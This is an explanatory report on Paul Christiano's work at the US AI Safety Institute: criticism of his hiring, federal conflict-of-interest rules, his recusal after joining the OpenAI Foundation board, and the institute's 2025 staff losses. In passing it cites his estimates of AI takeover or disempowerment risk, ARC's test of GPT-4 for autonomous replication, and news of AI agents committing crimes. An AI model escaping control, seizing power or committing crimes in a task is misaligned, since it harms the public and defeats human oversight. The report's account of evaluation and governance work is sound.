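The 46% figure is the closest to the "50 percent" in the headlines, but at least 24 of those 46 percentage points cover scenarios without an AI takeover. Christiano thought, for example, that AI might speed up other technologies so much that one of them would kill people. He also distinguished takeover from extinction, because AI systems might seize control but leave most people alive.

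All of Christiano's estimates assume that people will try to prevent the worst. He told a reader that he would raise the 15% to about 50% if nobody tried. He advised treating the numbers as having half a significant figure, and admitted that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and that he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate.

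Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote on X that Christiano had "pulled random numbers out of his behind". She had a fair point about NIST, because a measurement agency is supposed to show how it got a number and how far off it might be. Christiano's numbers came with no method that anyone else could repeat. An evaluator who already expects disaster may also be biased toward reading an ambiguous result as a warning. Christiano had written that the danger of underestimating models was "much larger" than the danger of causing an accident while testing them.

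But he never presented these numbers as measurements, and no one proposed that NIST publish them. His organization's earlier model tests are a better guide to how he would do the job. When ARC tested GPT-4 in 2023, it found the model "ineffective" at replicating autonomously, a result that a team determined to find danger would not have reported. This is only one result, though, and GPT-4 was too weak for the judgment to be difficult. His policy views were also milder than "doomer" suggests. He thought the risk at the time was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and reacting to growing danger, and he wanted regulation to back up the companies' own safety policies.

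His estimates have since become more urgent. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. His 2023 estimates had no such deadline, so they can't be compared directly with the new one. A critic of the appointment could take the new estimate as further proof of alarmism. Christiano says AI has advanced fast enough to turn a hypothetical risk into a near one.

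### The way the department hired him

VentureBeat described the post as non-political, which makes Raimondo's alleged role awkward. In February Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and once led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, had told VentureBeat that she loved having the institute inside NIST. The staff there are career employees, she said, so the work is "not at the whims of whoever is in power". If a cabinet secretary personally picks the head of testing, that protection is weaker even if the pick is good, because her successor can pick someone worse in the same way. The rapid turnover of directors in 2026, including the removal of Collin Burns within a week, made that risk more credible.

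Kaushik wrote on X that if NIST could hire someone quickly, it "should be celebrated not frowned upon", and that the deadlines in Biden's order required speed. He was right that a fast hire isn't necessarily improper, but a manager's use of direct-hire authority will look a lot like favoritism to colleagues.

The public record doesn't show which of these happened. In its announcement, the department didn't state which hiring authority it used, whether it advertised the job, or whether it considered anyone else. The department didn't address this objection, though it was the easiest one to answer.

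### Hypothetical risks and NIST's way of measuring

Kaushik, who defended Christiano's qualifications, also described the scientists' professional worry. He said that NIST does "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that an evaluation program for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was uncharted territory. A technician can check a scale with a known weight, but an evaluator testing whether a model could help start an epidemic has no known case to check the test against. The House letter also said that developing good evaluations "could itself take years", even before anyone considers how people actually use the models.

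Some people in Christiano's own field also doubted that AI safety research belonged at NIST. They were afraid that NIST would slow the research down, while the NIST scientists reportedly feared for NIST's standards. In *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter called NIST "a very conservative organization" that sets standards for well-established science, and thought it a poor place for research whose basic concepts were still in dispute. Another argued that units of measurement work because they reflect laws of nature, and that nobody has found such laws for AI.

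Others in the thread suggested that groups such as METR could invent the tests and a government body could turn the good ones into explicit standards. One pointed out that Christiano wasn't going to NIST to do alignment research. Testing whether a model can do a particular thing is much closer to measurement than working out how to give it good intentions. A third commenter thought that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy might have been a better place for national security work, but that the executive order had given the job to NIST, so people should help NIST do it well.

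Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, agreed that the order was decisive and deplored it. She told Ars Technica that NIST "has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios" and called this the underlying problem that had led to Christiano's appointment. She and Kaushik disagreed about nearly everything else, but if they were right about this, the objectors' real disagreement was with the White House, because any other evaluator in the post would have had the same instructions.

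Bender also objected that talk of AI safety "takes people out of the picture", when the concern should be what people do with technology. This objection has some force against tests for AI takeover, but much less against the job that the department described, because a terrorist using a model to make a weapon is an example of what people do with technology.

The word "hypothetical" has also aged badly, at least for hacking, since Trump's order of June 2026 itself relies on tests of that ability.

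### What a hiring official could have done differently

The easiest improvement would have been to tell NIST's scientists first. Two or three senior measurement experts could have interviewed Christiano and given Kelly their views in writing. They might still have opposed him, but only after questioning him about his methods. The department would also have learned how many people were seriously thinking of leaving. Kelly could have talked to them if there were only two, but Kaushik's advice to reconsider would have applied if there were twenty from the same laboratory.

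The department should also have published the job description as soon as the story broke. For forty days the public knew from VentureBeat that an effective altruist was about to get a "crucial" post, but had no official description of it. A single page would have shown that the job was mostly testing for national security risks and had no regulatory power. The department could have explained its hiring process without breaking its rule against discussing individual employees. If Raimondo did choose Christiano herself, admitting it and giving her reasons would have been better than letting an anonymous source reveal it.

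Most of the worry about bias is better handled in the design of the tests than in hiring. Before testing a model, the institute could write down which result would count as dangerous and have someone from outside the AI safety field review the design. These steps would catch an evaluator who is too eager to find danger or one who hopes to please the companies. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer and a NIST veteran, was well placed to organize this.

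Asking candidates whether they are effective altruists would achieve much less. It would deter some of the few qualified people, and their answers would not show how carefully they test. Questions about their employers, grants and investments are more useful because an ethics officer can act on the answers. None of this would have satisfied Bender, who objected to the assignment itself. It might have taken the department two or three weeks, but the department had that time, since it announced the appointment nearly six weeks after the story appeared.

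## Handling ties to nonprofits and AI companies

Federal ethics rules mainly cover ties that an ethics officer can look up, such as jobs, board seats, shares and contracts, and do much less about beliefs, friendships and hopes of a future job. Christiano, for example, came to the institute from a nonprofit in 2024, went back to running it in 2026 while still advising the institute, and then joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The rules probably required little of him until he joined that board. He then withdrew from all model evaluations, which had been the main part of his job.

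### Financial interests

The strictest rule is a criminal law. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title forbids officials to work on matters in which they knowingly have a financial interest. An ethics officer applying it to an evaluator would ask four questions:

1. Would the evaluator take part personally and substantially? Advice, recommendations and investigation count as well as decisions, so an adviser with no power to decide anything can still break the law.
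2. Is it a "particular matter"? A contract with one company is, and so is a guideline aimed at a small, identifiable group, such as the developers of frontier models. A broad policy affecting the whole economy isn't.
3. Whose money is at stake? The law treats the interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner as the official's own. It does the same for any organization that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, or is negotiating with about a job.
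4. Would the matter affect that interest directly and predictably? The effect must be real, not speculative, but it can be small.

An evaluator with a conflict of interest can sell the shares or resign from the outside post that creates it, or stay out of the matter (recusal). The official who appointed the evaluator can also grant a written waiver, but only in advance, after full disclosure, and on finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the evaluator's work. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the executive branch's ethics rules, also has standing exemptions for interests such as diversified mutual funds.

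Directors are covered even if they own no shares and take no pay, because the law looks at what the organization owns.

### Former employers

The impartiality rule can cover ties that don't involve the official's money. The CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, written for its own staff, includes ties to anyone the employee has served within the last year as an officer, director, trustee, consultant, contractor or employee. For a year after moving from METR to the institute, an engineer would therefore have to consider whether to work on a contract with METR. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the engineer's impartiality.

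An engineer whose involvement would raise concerns about appearances must stay out of the work unless the agency authorizes it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency has to find that the government's interest in the engineer's participation outweighs those concerns. A manager at an office with few experienced evaluators could make that case quite easily. An employee with a financial interest still needs a waiver, because the authorization doesn't remove the restrictions in criminal law.

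The impartiality rule applies only to matters involving specific parties. The Office of Government Ethics's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* gives contracts, grants and permits as examples, and says a general rulemaking is not one. The engineer from METR could therefore help write general testing guidance from the first day, even if METR had strong views about it.

A longer limit applies when an employer gives a departing employee a special payout after learning of the move to government. The employee has to stay out of specific matters involving that employer for two years, unless the agency waives the requirement.

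### After leaving government

Section 207 of the same criminal code limits what former officials can do for a new employer, but it doesn't stop them from taking the job. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Post-Employment*, people who worked personally and substantially on a specific matter can never represent anyone before the government on that matter. The ban lasts two years if the matter was only under their official responsibility during their last year. Senior officials also can't contact their old agency on any subject during a one-year "cooling-off" period, as PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* explains.

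These Section 207 bans stop former employees from speaking to the government on someone else's behalf. An evaluator who tested a company's model could join the company the next week and help it prepare for its next test, as long as someone else talked to the government about the earlier test. They therefore did not prevent Elizabeth Kelly from later moving from the institute to Anthropic.

Federal employees looking for outside work must stay out of matters that directly affect the prospective employer's finances, and some must also tell their agency within three days of starting job negotiations, according to the law firm guide *Hiring From the Federal Government*.

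### Part-time advisers

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Special Government Employees*, Congress had concluded that the government couldn't get the expertise it needed if temporary experts had to give up their private careers. Section 208's ban on financial conflicts explicitly covers these employees. Other restrictions depend on how many days they are expected to serve in a year, according to Department of Commerce guidance (2017).

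| | Under 60 days | 61 to 130 days | More than 130 days (ordinary employee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing others before federal agencies | Forbidden on specific matters the employee worked on for the government | Also forbidden on specific matters pending at the Commerce Department | Also forbidden to act as anyone's agent or attorney, with a few exceptions |
| Outside pay for doing government work | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
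| Raising money for a political party | Allowed off duty | Allowed off duty | Forbidden |

A nonprofit can keep paying its director's salary for the days the director spends at the institute, as long as it isn't paying for a particular action, which the Department of Commerce says would be a bribe. The one-year cooling-off period doesn't apply to special government employees who worked fewer than 60 days in their last year.

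Most executive branch ethics rules don't apply to contractors, according to Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design*. An office could avoid the ethics paperwork by hiring an expert on contract, but it would lose most of the protection that paperwork provides.

### What the rules miss

None of these rules would have settled the 2024 complaint about Christiano's ties to effective altruism. The impartiality rule covers organizations in which an employee is an active participant, but effective altruism is a movement with no membership list, and giving to its charities or posting on its forums is not running an organization. A rule about beliefs would be hard to write and probably unconstitutional.

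The regulation also leaves out most friendships. It covers members of the employee's household and close relatives. Christiano shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times. If they still lived together, Christiano would have to consider staying out of any matter in which Amodei was a party or represented one. The rule has no separate category for former housemates, even if they remain close.

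Section 208 also leaves a gap for donors, because it attributes a nonprofit's own financial interests to its director but not the interests of the people who fund it. In 2024 letters to federal agencies, Senator Ted Cruz wrote of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows on loan from outside organizations were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The letters concerned AI policy fellows across the government and are not evidence that anyone at the institute did this.

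Hopes of a future job at an AI company may matter most. An evaluator earning less than $200,000 knows that the companies being tested could pay several times as much, and so has an incentive to seem reasonable to them. No rule covers this until the evaluator applies for a job or starts discussing one.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor may decline to assign work because of appearance concerns that the impartiality rule doesn't cover. A supervisor could use this to keep an evaluator from testing a close friend's model without accusing anyone of misconduct, but only if someone else can do the test.

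### What Christiano gave up in April 2024

The clearest record is of Christiano's tie to Anthropic, where he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees had no financial stake in the company but were due to choose a majority of its directors within four years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company's later statement that Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to take the job at the institute.

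Christiano's departure from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is less well documented. In January 2026, ARC's website listed him only as its founder. Jacob Hilton was president, and Christiano was not among the three board members. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, also gives Hilton's title as executive director. Christiano had clearly stopped running ARC by then, probably when he joined the government, but no public document gives the date he left its board or payroll.

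Christiano may have had no position at METR to give up. METR's *Updates* show that it announced its separation from ARC on 19 September 2023 and completed it by 4 December, more than four months before his appointment. They also list a new executive director at METR ten days after Raimondo named Christiano, but no post or resignation for him. This omission is weak evidence, because organizations don't always announce an adviser's departure.

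In reply to questions under his LessWrong post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano said that he held no equity in OpenAI when he joined NIST. He also said that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which a questioner said included a promise not to disparage the company. The impartiality rule covers contractual relationships as well as jobs, so an ethics officer ought to have asked whether the agreement was still in force before letting him test OpenAI's models. Federal employees' confidential financial reports would show whether he owned shares, but the public can't read them.

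Together, the rules would have required fairly little of him in 2024. He had left OpenAI three years earlier, well outside the one-year period. The rules would have covered ARC until about April 2025, but this mattered only if the institute gave ARC a contract or grant. METR was a separate organization, and he had apparently never worked for it, although a cautious ethics officer would have noticed that its staff had been his colleagues until December 2023.

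The rule was hardest to apply to Anthropic. Christiano had served the Trust and not the company, so a literal reading might have let him test Anthropic's models at once. But he had recently helped oversee who sat on the company's board, and the institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, only four months after he left the Trust. It would have been sensible to keep him off Anthropic's models until April 2025. There is no public record of whether the institute did so, and nobody has published a recusal, an authorization or a waiver for his first year.

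### METR's dealings with the institute

METR lists two formal submissions to NIST and the institute after Christiano arrived. On 2 June 2024 it commented on NIST's draft advice about the risks of generative AI. On 8 September it responded to the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It asked for fuller guidance on safeguards and on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test doesn't underestimate it.

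METR also sent comments to two other parts of the Commerce Department, one on AI accountability in June 2023 and one on proposed reporting requirements in October 2024. The list runs to November 2026 and shows no later submission to the institute. Over the same two years, it shows regular tests and reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public comment is one of the most open ways to contact an agency, since companies, rival nonprofits and private citizens can all use it. But Christiano's job included writing guidance on testing, and METR's response to the misuse draft arrived 145 days after his appointment, so he may well have helped decide which of its suggestions to adopt. The impartiality rule wouldn't have prevented this, because general guidance doesn't involve specific parties.

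Neither METR nor the institute has disclosed any arrangement to keep Christiano away from METR's comments. The institute could have had a colleague from NIST's measurement staff handle them and publish a short explanation of which ones the institute accepted. That would have taken a few hours and answered any suspicion that Christiano was favoring an evaluator that began inside his own nonprofit.

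### One day a week in summer 2026

In June 2026 Christiano's MATS profile described him as a technical adviser at the institute who had "previously" run ARC. By August the updated profile listed both jobs as current. By his own account, he had returned to ARC as executive director and was working one day a week at the institute as a special government employee.

One day a week comes to about 52 days a year, which is 40% of the 130 days the category allows and just under the 60-day threshold. Two weeks of full-time work to test a new model would add eight days to his usual two and bring his total for the year to 60. One more day would bar him from representing anyone on specific matters pending at the Commerce Department. The figure of 52 assumes a full year on this schedule, and no public record shows how much he worked before the summer.

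Because he was running ARC again, Section 208 treated ARC's financial interests as his own. He couldn't advise the institute on giving ARC a grant, for example. Few other matters would have created a conflict, because ARC does theoretical research and no longer tests models for companies.

His work for AI developers is more of a concern. He said in the summer that he would keep advising developers as well as governments, but he didn't name them or say whether they paid him. Unlike Section 208, the impartiality rule lists consultants, so consulting for a developer would raise doubts about his testing its models during the work and for a year afterwards. His ethics officer presumably knew which developers he advised, but outsiders couldn't tell which evaluations he should have avoided.

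### The OpenAI board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, which builds OpenAI's models. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group and owns a large stake in it, which a commenter on his LessWrong post put at 26%. The commenter also noted that the Foundation can appoint and replace all of the company's directors.

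This changed his legal position, even though he says he still owns no OpenAI equity. Because he is a director of the Foundation, Section 208 treats its shareholding as his own. If a government test moved OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would gain or lose $2.6 billion. An official could hardly find an interest of this size too small to matter, so a waiver for testing OpenAI's models would be very hard to justify.

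The Foundation announced that he would recuse himself, as a government adviser, from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Financial News described the recusal more narrowly, as covering government work related to OpenAI. The Foundation's wording also covers tests of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

His recusal should also have begun before the announcement. Section 208 applies from the start of negotiations, and for this purpose the ethics rules treat a directorship as a job. Neither side has said when the talks began or whether he avoided work on OpenAI's models during them. The institute could clear this up by publishing a date.

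### Why the recusal covers rival models

OpenAI competes with the other developers for customers, so a finding about one of them can affect the others. If the institute found that a rival's model gave dangerous help to hackers, the rival might delay its release or add safeguards that made it less useful, and some customers would go to OpenAI. A good result could have the opposite effect. An OpenAI director who helped design or grade the test would therefore have an interest in the outcome.

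Staying out of all evaluations probably goes further than the law requires, because some tests of Gemini, for example, would affect OpenAI's finances too remotely to count as "direct and predictable". But that rule is much easier to follow than deciding separately for every model, often at short notice, when a mistake could be a crime.

Confidential information is another reason. Developers let the institute test models before release, and a competitor could learn from the results what is coming and how good it is. Ethics rules forbid officials to use nonpublic information for private benefit, but an official who also sits on OpenAI's board can't forget those results when the board discusses its plans. Anthropic or Google might reasonably hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if an OpenAI director could see how it performed. Since the institute can test models only with developers' consent,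 it could lose access after even a small loss of trust.

### What work is left

Christiano can do much less at the institute than before. He has given up evaluating models, which was the main part of the job he took in 2024. He also cannot work on the institute's agreement with OpenAI or compare American and Chinese models, since any such comparison would count as an evaluation.

It is less clear whether he can work on guidance. The impartiality rule doesn't cover general guidance, but Section 208 also covers matters that focus on a small class of companies, and only a handful of developers build frontier models. A guideline that made their testing slower or more expensive would affect OpenAI. The Foundation's announcement doesn't explain whether "model evaluations" includes writing the methods. On a cautious reading, he should not work on guidance aimed at frontier developers unless he has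 a waiver, but security advice for the many thousands of businesses that use AI would usually be fine.

He could still usefully spend one day a week explaining alignment research to officials, helping the institute judge which research is worth following, training new staff to design experiments, and suggesting people to hire. He has also been at the institute since April 2024, longer than any of its 2026 directors, so he can tell a new director what it has already tried. But the institute already had other ways to get general scientific advice. The OpenAI appointment deprived it of an evaluator with his experience, and it had few ways to get another.

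### Criticism and defense

Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to sway regulation. It listed several other moves, including those of Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff who became an Anthropic director in February. Recusal addresses part of this criticism, because it keeps Christiano from influencing the government's tests of OpenAI. But he still knows how the institute tests models, and that knowledge would help any company preparing for a test.

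Some of Paul Christiano's harshest critics came from AI safety. One commenter on LessWrong, a former OpenAI associate, wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave in "low-integrity ways". The commenter resigned from Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, over Christiano's influence there, and argued that AI companies had largely captured the field. Others worried about his public voice. He had indicated that being a director softened his public writing, which one reader found funny so soon after front-page stories about AI agents committing crimes. Another reader thought his statement was stark by his earlier standards.

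In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk substantially, and he said his decision neither endorsed nor criticized its safety practices. He also asked outsiders to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that also suits his own appointment.

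Christiano's defenders thought he could do more good on the committee than outside it. One commenter considered technical work for OpenAI unethical but called this role defensible, and trusted him to leave and say why if it went badly. This commenter became less confident after learning about the exit agreement, but then found Christiano's explanation reasonable. Another suggested a division of labor in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up speaking freely, while others stay independent.

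How strong this defense is depends on what the committee can do. A commenter quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which authorizes the committee to halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The institute has never had that authority. If the committee is willing to use this power, Christiano may have more effect on the safety of OpenAI's models on the committee than he could have had as a government tester. But the benefit would be limited to one company, and the public would have to rely on the committee's own account of much of it.

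The two roles are also hard to combine. An independent government evaluator and a company director can both care about safety, but the director owes loyalty to the organization whose board he sits on. Resigning from the institute would have avoided this conflict. Keeping him under a broad recusal appears lawful from the public record and preserves some useful advice, but it lets critics say that an OpenAI director works at the office that tests OpenAI.

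### Whether he still advises the institute

Accounts from September 2026 differ on whether he had left CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he "served" as a senior adviser, which suggests he had left. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a government safety office under the Commerce Department. These claims conflict, because CAISI was that office. The reporter may have confused his old post as head of AI safety with his later one as adviser. The OpenAI Foundation used the present tense and said he "will recuse himself" as an adviser, which would have been pointless if he had already left. Its account is the most reliable of the three because it had just vetted him for its board.

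Christiano was therefore still advising the institute on 9 September 2026. No public statement since the institute was renamed later that month confirms whether he stayed. If he has left, Section 207 would let him keep his OpenAI seat, but he could never represent the company before the government on a specific agreement he worked on as an official.

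## Staff losses in 2025 and where people went

The institute lost three of its original leaders in early 2025, during the change of administration. It lost few people to the mass dismissals that journalists had expected to empty it. NIST planned to dismiss 497 people but dismissed 73 on 3 March, none of them technical staff. Nobody has published a count of the people who left after Lutnick reorganized the institute that June.

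### Departures with the change of administration

Elizabeth Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving as director, and her last day was 5 February 2025, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. She wrote that the institute's "future is bright" and did not publicly explain why she was leaving. Her departure was not surprising, since she had helped write the executive order that Trump revoked on his first day.

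Kelly later joined Anthropic. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, an undated speaker biography, lists her as Head of Beneficial Deployments. The title suggests that she works on useful applications of AI, not lobbying or model testing. Critics of movement between government and industry will still notice that she oversaw the institute's agreement with Anthropic before she joined the company.

Rob Reich had left before her, on 17 January, three days before the inauguration. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Reich (2025) said he had seriously considered staying. Stanford had lent him to the government during his sabbatical, and he wanted to spend the rest of it on his own projects before returning to full-time teaching in September. He also mentioned uncertainty about the institute's future.

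Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, went to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to direct its work on AI and emerging technology. Brookings (2025) announced the appointment on 30 January and gave 10 March as her first day, so she had decided to leave almost three weeks before anyone reported the planned dismissals. It is less clear when she left the institute. Brookings called her NIST's chief AI adviser and didn't mention the institute, and by March Reich was describing Christiano as the institute's chief technology officer. Either Christiano had taken over her title or Reich was using it loosely.

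Reich knew of "a few other people" who had left, all by choice, but he didn't name them. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also stepped down at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. When the dismissals began, neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute had a permanent head.

### Why a new office was so exposed

New federal employees serve a trial period, usually one year but sometimes two, during which the government can dismiss them much more easily than other employees. On the first day of Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing these probationary employees. The administration wanted quick savings, so they were an obvious group to start with.

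The 497 people on NIST's list made up about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees, but the rule covered a much larger share of the institute, which was newer. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from Dean Ball's newsletter on AI policy, says that virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation. The institute had appointed its first director in February 2024 and most of its other leaders in April, and it was still taking on "a bunch of new people" that summer, when Reich attended a staff retreat of 20 to 25. An engineer who joined in July 2024 would have been seven months into a one-year probation when the first reports of dismissals appeared. Even Christiano, if he had the usual one-year period, would not have finished it until April 2025.

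Long government experience did not necessarily protect staff, because probation can also apply to people who have moved between agencies or just become managers. Conrad Stosz, the head of policy, had worked in government for years. MeriTalk reported that he switched from a temporary assignment to a permanent job in August 2024, and this may have put him back on probation.

The government had only recently recruited many of these people. Biden's "AI Talent Surge" had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, and officials planned to hire more than 500 further experts by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Cutting the newest employees removes people hired for the previous administration's most recent priorities.

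Axios (2025) left open, in a story of 20 February, whether the institute was a target or simply new. There was some reason to suspect it was a target. Vice President JD Vance had just told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff had not been invited to the summit. But the same rule put at risk more than half of the staff of CHIPS for America, who funded semiconductor factories. Both offices were new, which is enough to explain why they were on the list.

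### From 497 planned dismissals to 73

The figure of 497 comes from Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, published on 19 February 2025 and based on unnamed sources. The planned cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the CHIPS staff who worked on manufacturing incentives, and 67% of those who worked on research and development. Axios gave no figure for the institute but wrote that, with these cuts, it "is gutted".

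Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. Its sources said NIST was preparing to dismiss "as many as roughly 500" people, that some had already received verbal notice, and that the final scope was undecided. It said the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

Other outlets repeated the stronger version. Meyer (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the dismissals "may prove fatal" to the institute, and Lawfare repeated Axios's word "gut". Both relied on the reports of 19 February, so they add no independent evidence. All four sources described planned dismissals.

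NIST carried out its dismissals on Monday 3 March. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) both reported 73 dismissals, including 42 CHIPS staff. The 73 were about 15% of the number planned and 2% of NIST's workforce. Axios added that none were technical staff.

Did any of them work at the institute? Nobody has identified one. The other 31 people worked outside the CHIPS offices, and neither story says where, so an administrator or a policy adviser at the institute could have been among them. But later accounts all point the same way:

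- On 6 March the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the think tank's posting of Ball's essay, said that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition".
- In the talk that FAR.AI published on 11 March, Reich said that cuts to probationary staff had not yet hit the institute and that the "vast majority" of people hired under Biden still worked there.
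- Shortly before the June renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described the institute as having "narrowly" dodged major cuts.

Reich had left in January and qualified his account with "to the best of my knowledge". Still, he knew the team, and neither he nor Ball had any obvious reason to play down the damage. Contrary to the forecast that it would be gutted, the institute almost certainly lost no technical staff in the dismissals, and probably few or no others.

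It is unclear why NIST dismissed so many fewer people than it had planned. A federal court in California had ruled that OPM had no authority to order agencies to fire people, and OPM then revised its memo to say that it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling and the revised memo may have made officials more cautious, but the ruling concerned six other agencies, and NIST still dismissed people. Nextgov reported that one dismissed employee complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it".

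The ruling also can't explain why NIST spared the technical staff. Someone seems to have gone through the list by occupation. Lutnick, who took over the Commerce Department that February, is one candidate. At his confirmation hearing he had said NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world, and they understand AI technology". But there is no public evidence that he stepped in, and he had also told senators he would review the department's AI programs.

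### After the June reorganization

The institute could still shrink without more dismissals. In late February the White House told agencies to plan large staff reductions and to hire no more than one person for every four who left, according to the American Institute of Physics. If NIST had applied that ratio to the institute alone, eight departures from a team of 25 would have allowed two hires and left a team of 19. NIST could instead have taken more of the losses elsewhere, and there is no public record of how it divided them.

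Lutnick's announcement of 3 June changed the institute's name and tasks but did not mention layoffs. A week later, in a slide presentation, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the institute would stay inside NIST and keep working with its other AI programs. The slides also listed seven changes in NIST's leadership. Six of the seven people had only acting appointments, as did the director, Craig Burkhardt, who presented the slides, so whoever ran the institute that summer reported to people who might soon be replaced.

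No source gives the number of departures after 3 June, and no named departure has a published date after that. Stosz and Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, have both left, but their current employers' pages don't give the dates. Either could have left when the old administration did or after the reorganization.

The institute was recruiting again by December 2025, when it advertised technical research jobs. This is good evidence that the hiring limits had loosened, but it doesn't show whether the jobs were meant to replace staff who had left or to expand the team.

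### Where people went

Russell returned to the University of Southern California. His profile at the university's Information Sciences Institute, *Adam Russell*, confirms that he had served at the AI Safety Institute under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the Commerce Department's announcement of his appointment had left unclear. He directed the university's AI division and then went on loan again, this time to the National Science Foundation, where he leads a program called X-Labs.

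Stosz went to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Its fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors finance projects, lists him as head of governance. He is the only one of the leaders known to have left who moved to an organization like the one Christiano came from.

| Person | Role at the institute | Left | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
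| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | 17 January 2025 | Stanford University, due to resume full-time teaching in September | Reich |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | 5 February 2025 | Anthropic | Insurance Journal for the exit, Concordia for the job |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | By 10 March 2025 | Brookings Institution | Brookings |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | No published date | University of Southern California, then on loan to the National Science Foundation | ISI |
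| Conrad Stosz | Head of policy | No published date | Transluce | Manifund |

Only one of the five leaders went to an AI company. Two went to universities, one to a think tank and one to an AI safety nonprofit. Reich and Russell returned to the employers that had lent them to the institute, so three took new jobs.

The table does not include Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, or Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer. The Department of Commerce named both in April 2024, but no later official biography or employer's page has been found that shows whether they left or where they went. Of the eight leaders who arrived in early 2024, five have left, Christiano stayed, and the status of these two is unconfirmed.

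That proportion is not a reliable guide to the whole staff. The leaders were far more likely than anyone else to leave, because several were on loan or closely tied to Biden's policies, and far more likely to have a public biography when they did. Reich said that most of the staff remained in March 2025, when at least two of the eight leaders had already left. An engineer who resigned that autumn for a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind might not have announced it publicly.

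The people missing from the table probably also went to different places. None of the five who left tested frontier models as their main job, and the companies and METR pay most for people who do. Nobody in the table went to METR, RAND or the data company Scale AI, but some of the technical staff may have.

A website can also wrongly suggest that someone has left. At FAR.AI, Reich mentioned Tony Wang, who had joined the institute in mid-2024 and whom Reich had seen listed as an affiliate on FAR.AI's website. The listing doesn't show that Wang left the institute for FAR.AI, because an affiliation can predate a government job or continue alongside it, and Reich did not say that Wang had left. Reich's remark is better evidence about recruitment, because Wang is a second technical employee with ties to a safety nonprofit.

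### Who stayed and what they could still do

Christiano, who led testing of frontier models, was the most important person to stay through the dismissals and the renaming. Most of his colleagues were also still there in March 2025. As far as Reich knew, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary testing arrangements.

Reich thought the companies had good reason to continue. A developer whose model the government has tested can say that it didn't rely only on its own evaluation, which might help if the model is later involved in a disaster and somebody sues. This reason applies under any president, but only if the testers are competent. The companies would have lost interest quickly if the technical staff had left.

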